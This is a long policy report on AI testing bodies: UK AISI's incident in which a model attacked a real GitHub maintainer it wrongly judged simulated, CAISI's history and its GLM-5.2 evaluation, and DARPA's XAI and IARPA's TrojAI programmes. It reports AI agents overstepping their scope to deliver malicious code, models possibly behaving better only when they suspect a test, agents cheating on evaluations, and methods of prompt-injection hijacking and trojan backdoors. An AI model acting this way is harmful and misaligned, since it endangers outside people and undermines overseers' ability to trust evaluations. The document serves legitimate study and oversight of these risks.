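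All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its task. Mythos 5 produced such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain this well. But the maintainer was real, so the convenient conclusion was also false, and bad arguments are harder to spot when their conclusion is true. The replays therefore do not fully separate a bias towards finishing the task from a general habit of assuming that everything is a test. A case in which the agent could succeed only by treating the world as real would help distinguish them.

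### A hundred new scenarios

To find out whether the July behaviour was a one-off, AISI generated 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each one specified an in-scope target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason for not trying that appeared in the models' reasoning.

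| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
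| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates because it shows why models didn't attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's main reason for not attacking was that an attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for its history in 153 of its 200 runs.

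Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5, but AISI could not establish that they are. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The newer models did so far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The experiment cannot show whether their better behaviour comes from better alignment or from recognising the test.

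GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the victims were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly stated that it was in one. OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

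### The developer's investigation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the July behaviour revealed about Mythos 5's alignment. The company found unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, and analysed the GitHub case in depth and the other eight transcripts more briefly. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the conduct severe.

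Anthropic also ran replays. Starting from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The other models look worse in AISI's replays, where ten models, including Mythos 5, continued the attack in 42% of runs overall. The difference may be because Anthropic measured how often a model started the attack, while AISI gave each model an attack already under way. If that is the explanation, many models that would rarely begin such an attack will continue one they find in their notes. This would be worrying because agents on long tasks depend on summaries of what they did earlier.

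Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for a different incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. Both statements may be true, since the incidents differed. To check the first, an outsider would need Anthropic's help to run its monitors on the July transcripts.

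### What each could see

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the model attack because it thought its target was simulated, and do other models do the same? | What does the behaviour reveal about the model's alignment? |
| July transcripts | Its own, complete | Complete for a few researchers, redacted for a larger group |
| Written reasoning | Complete for every model it analysed, including OpenAI's | Complete for its own models |
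| Model internals | Its experiments relied on what models wrote and did | Holds the weights |
| Training history | Lacked the information it needed | Holds the records |

Developers usually give AISI access. In this case AISI held the transcripts, and Anthropic needed an agreement with AISI to read them. Anthropic could study this incident only because AISI had run the test.

AISI also had the full reasoning of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which competitors would not normally show each other, so it could establish that the problem was not confined to one developer. This ability to compare companies is probably the strongest argument in the episode for a public laboratory.

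AISI's main disadvantage was that it could describe the bad reasoning but not trace it to a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence about training is indirect, and they recommend that researchers with detailed information about it investigate further. In practice, those researchers would be Anthropic's staff or people to whom Anthropic gives access.

A developer can also search on a scale that AISI cannot. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned roughly 481 million internal transcripts after other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and found no further cases as severe. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed an incident, which Anthropic found only after noticing more transcripts while gathering material for an independent review by METR.

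Both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models are aware of being tested. However, AISI itself says only that it cannot tell.

Where AISI and Anthropic agree, their findings are not fully independent, because they studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. AISI ran its simulations on its own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic had published, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 both to run the simulated environment and to classify the results. If Opus 5 fails to recognise some kinds of attack, AISI's figures may omit them. AISI is now giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

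### Was the test itself at fault?

Critics of AISI gave a simpler explanation, that it had given capable hacking agents an internet connection and had not watched them closely enough. Obsolete praised AISI's openness but asked why it was running such a test without better real-time monitoring and internet controls, days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. AISI had not told the agents to avoid the internet, and its technical report listed five features of the test that might have contributed to the incident, including the disabled safeguards, according to Pinsent Masons. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly, The Indian Express reported. That is a fair description of the final hour, but the test had started three days earlier, and the outside reviewer, rather than AISI, rejected the malicious code.

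The set-up cannot be the whole explanation, because the seven models tested in it behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while the other six models did so in 1 of their 79 combined. But the effect of the "DO NOT ATTACK" section suggests that clearer rules would have prevented many of the attacks. A network without open internet access would also have protected the maintainer, whatever the model did.

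AISI largely accepted the criticism. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. AISI also maintained that the model's behaviour needed a separate explanation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, but that people outside laboratories also increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. AISI had allowed internet access to imitate a real attacker, so under the new restrictions an agent may look less dangerous than it is.

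## The US testing centre at the Department of Commerce

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is part of NIST and tests frontier models. Five leading American developers have agreed to let it test their models before release. But CAISI has far less money than AISI, it lost two directors in 2026, and it has published very little since June of that year.

### Changes of name and mandate

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI and shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions, according to a presentation NIST (2026) gave its advisers in March. One of these actions is to study Chinese frontier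 models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points.

In September 2026 President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By mid-October CAISI had changed its name again to match. It was already the industry's main point of contact in government under the old name, so its role seems to have changed little.

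NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.
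- Assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.
- Coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
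- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

CAISI's mandate covers fewer dangers than AISI's but more kinds of work. AISI studies emotional dependence on chatbots and models that escape human oversight, and CAISI's list of tasks names neither. CAISI also has a commercial role, which AISI's research agenda does not include. That role can conflict with CAISI's work on dangers, because a damaging finding about an American model could help a foreign regulator argue for the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to resist.

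### Agreements with five developers

CAISI was working with OpenAI and Anthropic by 2025, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Besides early access, CAISI's memoranda of understanding cover testing after release, provide for confidential sharing of results, and waive the terms of service so that testers may try to jailbreak a model, according to NIST. Under a different kind of agreement, outside evaluators and universities, including METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon, give CAISI private tests and data on how AI is spreading. CAISI also chairs a government task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.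 The task force is meant to combine CAISI's skill in testing models with the other agencies' knowledge of what a dangerous answer looks like.

There is some evidence that developers act on the results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made because of research by CAISI and AISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The later record looks weaker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some, since its agreements allow it to report privately. But outsiders have little to judge it by except its published evaluations, which since 2025 have mostly been of Chinese models.

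### How CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the methods in enough detail to follow.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's help. It used a compressed version of the model, apparently the same one Z.ai serves to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt Z.ai had supplied. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

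CAISI needed developers' cooperation to test the American models. It tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual filters. The models could still refuse requests, so the scores may slightly understate their abilities.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
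| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a software tool in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real problems in public software projects | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
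| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

The bottom two rows are nearly useless for ranking these models because they all score above 90%, mostly within a few points of each other. GLM-5.2 falls behind on long practical tasks. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and well below the older Opus 4.6.

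PortBench matters here because CAISI has not released it. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, and they choose which scores to advertise. CAISI found the same pattern with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

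Outsiders can't rerun a secret test, however, so they have to trust an agency with a declared interest in American dominance. CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese models, which gives some reason to trust it. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

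### From test scores to months behind

To say how far one model trails another, CAISI has to combine many tests into a single number. It borrows item response theory, which examiners developed to work out the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

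A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, which for GLM-5.2 came from 15 tests and 35 models. It then rescales the values so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

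CAISI then looks for an older American model with a similar score. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on cyber tasks alone it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The cyber result agrees with AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two institutes use different tests.

Using a single scale assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. It also hides uneven ability, which is presumably why CAISI fits cyber tasks separately. The computing limit may matter more. CAISI allowed the equivalent of one million tokens per task on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. It discounts input tokens heavily, so this limit is not directly comparable with AISI's, but AISI has found that newer models keep improving far beyond such limits. If the best American models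 gain more from extra computing than GLM-5.2 does, the true gap is wider than CAISI estimates.

### Hijacking and safeguards

CAISI also tested whether an attacker could take over an AI agent by planting instructions in the material the agent reads. It built an imitation office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, hid malicious instructions in them, and checked whether the agent carried them out. For each model, it used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured how well that attack worked on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

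Known attacks are a weak test, since developers can prepare for them. CAISI therefore uses an automated system that generates new attacks, keeps the most effective ones and improves them. CAISI then measures how many attempts it takes to break a model. GLM-5.2 took more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones, although CAISI tested this with only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions.

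GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for working attacks without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

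These results show only how easily GLM-5.2 can be misused through prompting. Because the model is open-weight, anyone can download it and remove its refusals, so even perfect scores would not have prevented a determined attacker from misusing it.

### Cheating in agent evaluations

An evaluation score reflects an agent's ability only if the agent didn't cheat. CAISI has published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standardised evaluations, and NIST counts this research as part of its work on securing agents. Cheating is possible because automated tests usually check only the result, so an agent that finds the answer to a hacking exercise online gets the same mark as one that breaks in.

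AISI has had the same problem in its own cyber tests. The obvious remedy, reading what the agent did, is slow. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it brute-forced an answer or failed only because the question was faulty.

Better test design also helps. PortBench scores a program on test cases the agent has not seen, so the agent gains nothing by writing code that handles only the examples it can see. CAISI has also drafted guidelines for other evaluators on making automated tests valid and reproducible. But its GLM-5.2 assessment omits how often the models cheated, a figure that would have made the cyber scores easier to interpret.

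### The money

Sources disagree about how much smaller CAISI's budget is than AISI's because they count CAISI's money differently. Congress appropriated up to $10m for fiscal 2026. CAISI also had a $10m loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology. Adding half of the loan brings the 2026 total to about $15m. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation and put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer used the $15m total and put AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets between $80m and $90m a year.

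The loan was due to end with the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September, so the lower figure may now be more accurate. For 2027, the White House asked Congress for $27m. It made that request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown how quickly models were getting better at hacking.

The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need $26m a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84m to do all of it. The minimal budget would not cover work with DARPA, the defence research agency that runs the AI Forge programme with the National Science Foundation. The institute put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15m would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing. The think tank wants CAISI to have more money, but its upper estimate is more credible because it is close to AISI's actual budget.

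More money alone would not solve the hiring problem, because pay for most federal workers is capped. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. CAISI has still attracted some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on models at OpenAI.

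### What happened in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reported. Chris Fall had taken over by early May. Around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In May the Commerce Department took the section about CAISI's new testing agreements off its website without giving a reason.

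On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order directs the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Giving access is voluntary, and the order rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

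The order gave the most sensitive cyber results to other agencies, but it formally left CAISI its own task of leading unclassified evaluations. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and that month the administration told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, though testing continued.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The point about DeepSeek fits the administration's own priorities, which makes it harder to dismiss than a general complaint about transparency.

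Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

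### What CAISI still published

The halt was only partial. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the first reports of the instruction, NIST released the full GLM-5.2 assessment, with 21 pages of methods and results. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) summarises it.

The simplest explanation would be that Chinese models are exempt, since exposing their weaknesses is one of CAISI's tasks and suits the administration. The White House may instead have approved this one document. Either way, the assessment also gives the cyber scores of three American models, including Mythos Preview, measured without their outer filters. So the administration cannot have considered every measure of an American model's hacking ability too dangerous to publish.

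CAISI appears to have published nothing since then. The GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest item on its web page after the name change in the autumn. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is more accurate for the months since July than for June.

### Secrecy and the White House

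CAISI has reasonable security grounds for publishing less. Criminals and foreign governments could use a detailed account of the attacks a model can carry out to decide which model to steal or misuse, and how. Some evaluations also draw on classified knowledge or concern unreleased models. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests for similar reasons, but it still publishes overall results, and the GLM-5.2 assessment shows that CAISI can do the same.

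The administration gives a different reason for moving CAISI's leaders. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that they needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Recent events partly support this. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on its abilities. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders, and CAISI's findings apparently had little influence. Nobody in government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Staff who report to the White House might at least be present when decisions are made, and some people quoted by the Associated Press thought the move could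 also bring more money.

Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also thought the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The removal of Burns makes political interference a real concern. However, CAISI was never very independent, because it answered to a commerce secretary whose directives shaped its agreements with developers, and it sat in a department whose main purpose is economic growth.

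The halt to publication is probably more serious than the new reporting line. If CAISI reported to the White House but still published its results, other researchers could compare them with their own and notice if something looked wrong. Without publication, they cannot tell whether anyone has changed a finding, regardless of who CAISI reports to.

### Proposals to fund, codify or move CAISI

CAISI's duties are not set out in law, so an administration can rewrite or drop them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre and its duties in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte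 called the $20m insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100m, then withdrew it. House rules limit how much such a bill can authorise, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the figure later. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had gone further in their draft Great American AI Act, which also sought to put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department but take it out of NIST, give it $100m a year, and have it license the private auditors that frontier developers would have to employ. These changes would make CAISI more like a regulator. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the energy, defence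 or state department instead. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with national security research, but a move would separate CAISI from NIST's specialists in measurement and standards.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping CAISI where it is and building a national AI laboratory alongside it. A contractor would run the laboratory with federal money, as the California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and could pay researchers more than the civil service can. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Similar laboratories have taken about 18 months to set up, and developers would release several generations of frontier models in that time.

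None of these plans had become law by the end of November 2026. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan had led to the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. The secretary would need technical advice quickly to use that power, and CAISI would be an obvious source.

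Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over on 3 January 2027. Obernolte said House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before then, with $100m a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The two disagree mainly about whether federal law should override stricter state laws, which has little to do with CAISI but could delay its funding. A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would require reviews before release and put the NSA in charge of them.

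## How two finished US programmes were run and judged

While CAISI mostly tests models that companies have already built, two other American agencies have paid outside teams to invent new ways of understanding and inspecting models. DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to make AI systems explain their decisions to their users. TrojAI, which began with a call for proposals in 2019, aimed to detect malicious behaviour planted in a model. It belonged to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies much as DARPA does for the military. XAI's success depended on how users responded to an explanation, whereas TrojAI's tests involved no people.

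### Starting from the problem

Much university science depends on peer-reviewed grants. Researchers propose their own questions, and other scientists grade the proposals before any work starts. DARPA and IARPA instead start from a problem defined by a programme manager, who recruits teams to work on it and can change the plan as results come in. David Gunning managed the XAI programme. His *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a meeting for prospective bidders in August 2016, set out the challenge problems, the evaluation and the milestones before anyone had applied.

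Jeff Alstott was TrojAI's first manager and Kristopher Reese its last. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) describes how officials would choose the teams. Applicants sent short concept papers, and only those with the best ones could submit a full proposal. These applicants received one another's concept papers, without the budgets, in case they wanted to team up. Officials then looked for a set of teams whose contributions fitted together, so a team could win funding for a tool that only helped others detect trojans.

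The Army Research Office told the winners that they were not competing with each other and should share code and meet weekly. There was still some rivalry, because NIST ranked their results on a public leaderboard. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four lead contractors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Four other organisations did the testing: NIST, Sandia National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The page gives no budget.

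IARPA planned TrojAI as a two-year effort with increasingly difficult stages. In 2022 it added a second phase covering more kinds of AI and also asked teams to repair models, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). The research teams finished in December 2024.

### Explaining decisions to users

DARPA wanted people to be able to understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Users should distrust a system that is about to make a mistake, so *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes systems that users can "appropriately" trust.

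The teams worked on two kinds of problem, according to the call for proposals quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*: picking out events of interest in a mixture of media, and controlling an autonomous system on simulated missions. DARPA suggested three technical strategies, which *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists as deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise. An interpretable model has a structure that people can follow from the start. Model induction leaves the original system unchanged and builds a simpler model that imitates it.

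DARPA also paid for work on the psychology of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the programme, has a chapter and a long appendix on testing explanations with human participants. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions that a user should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" These questions suggest testing whether users understand the system well enough to predict its mistakes, which is a stricter test than asking whether they like an explanation.

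Researchers now measure several such effects separately. A paper cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) covers users' satisfaction, curiosity, trust and mental models (their beliefs about how the system works). It also covers how well the person and the AI perform together. Results can differ between measures, because a clear and satisfying explanation may still leave a user with false beliefs about the system.

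Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people formed "fantastically wrong" mental models of AI systems and often kept them. They also found that many high-scoring agents were extremely brittle, failing when conditions changed, and were hard to explain. This is a problem for the whole approach, since there is no strategy to explain if an agent has not learned a stable one. The team had more success with causal models, which record cause and effect inside a system, but it was not always obvious how to present them to users.

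XAI made the term "explainable AI" popular among researchers, and DARPA asked for a software library that others could develop after the programme ended. The programme's methods were less ambitious than its name suggests. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), they mostly explained individual decisions after a model had made them. Such an explanation can help the person who has to act on the decision, but it doesn't show what the model would do with an untested input. By 2026 the subtitle of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* was calling for "an overdue paradigm shift".

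### Hidden triggers

Explanations of a model's ordinary decisions would miss a trojan, or backdoor. The Army Research Office gave the example of an attacker who takes a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labels them as speed limit signs, and adds them to a model's training data. A car using the model would stop at ordinary stop signs but drive through one with a yellow sticky note on it. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the trigger is rare. The password-locked models in the sandbagging contest by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic work in a similar way.

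TrojAI's teams had to write software to inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. They had the model's weights but not its training data, as a customer who bought a model might. The rules excluded methods in which a person made the judgement using the software's explanation of the model.

### A test round, step by step

The first round, in 2020, used models that classify images.

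1. The testers trained 1,200 models and planted trojans in about half.
2. NIST published 1,000 of them, marked as clean or trojaned, so that teams could develop their detectors.
3. Each team packaged its detector to run without supervision and sent it to NIST, which ran it on 100 models the team had never seen. The detector had 24 hours, or about 15 minutes per model, and no internet connection.
4. NIST posted the score. Teams could revise their detectors and try again, roughly every 12 hours.
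5. NIST ran the successful detectors on the last 100 models, to check that teams had not just tuned them to the test set through repeated attempts.

NIST ran the tests itself because, if the teams had run them, someone could have inspected a difficult model by hand. The results would then have reflected that person's skill as well as the detector's performance. This arrangement made testing harder, since research software often fails when its authors aren't there to fix it.

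The original score was cross-entropy loss, which penalises a detector according to how little probability it gave to the right answer:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Here p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the model has a trojan, and y is 1 if it has one and 0 if it is clean. Lower scores are better. A detector that gives a trojaned model a probability of 0.9 scores −ln 0.9, or 0.105, while a guess of 0.5 scores 0.693 whether or not the model has a trojan. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A probability of 0.9 for a clean model scores 2.3, and 0.999 scores 6.9.

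NIST averaged the loss over all the models. To complete the first round, a team needed an average below 0.3465, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). That is half the loss from always guessing 0.5. A detector that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.71 would just pass.

Four teams met the target on the test models, but only two of them also met it on the held-back models. IceTorch scored 0.225 with its best detector and Perspecta scored 0.281, while the other two teams scored 0.399 and 0.414. However, 100 models is a small sample, and NIST gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.117 for Perspecta. If that is the margin on each side, the detector's true average could have been above the target.

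### Changing the score

A detector's cross-entropy score depends on how well it tells trojaned models from clean ones and on whether it states the right degree of confidence. Teams found they could improve their scores by adjusting the confidence alone. In a later round on software that detects malicious PDF files, one team restricted its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and got the lowest loss of the round, 0.147. Another of the team's detectors separated trojaned models from clean ones better than any other entry, but its loss was higher, at 0.244.

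TrojAI therefore switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The change made sense for comparing research methods, but someone deciding whether to use a particular model still needs to know how much to trust its rating.

### Results across rounds

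Teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it became less reliable as models grew, probably because a larger model can spread a trojan over many small changes. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computation but was arguably the more successful method. The table gives the highest ROC-AUC the final report lists for trigger inversion in selected rounds, along with that detector's loss.

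| Models under test | Date of round | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Agents in a simple game | July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
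| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

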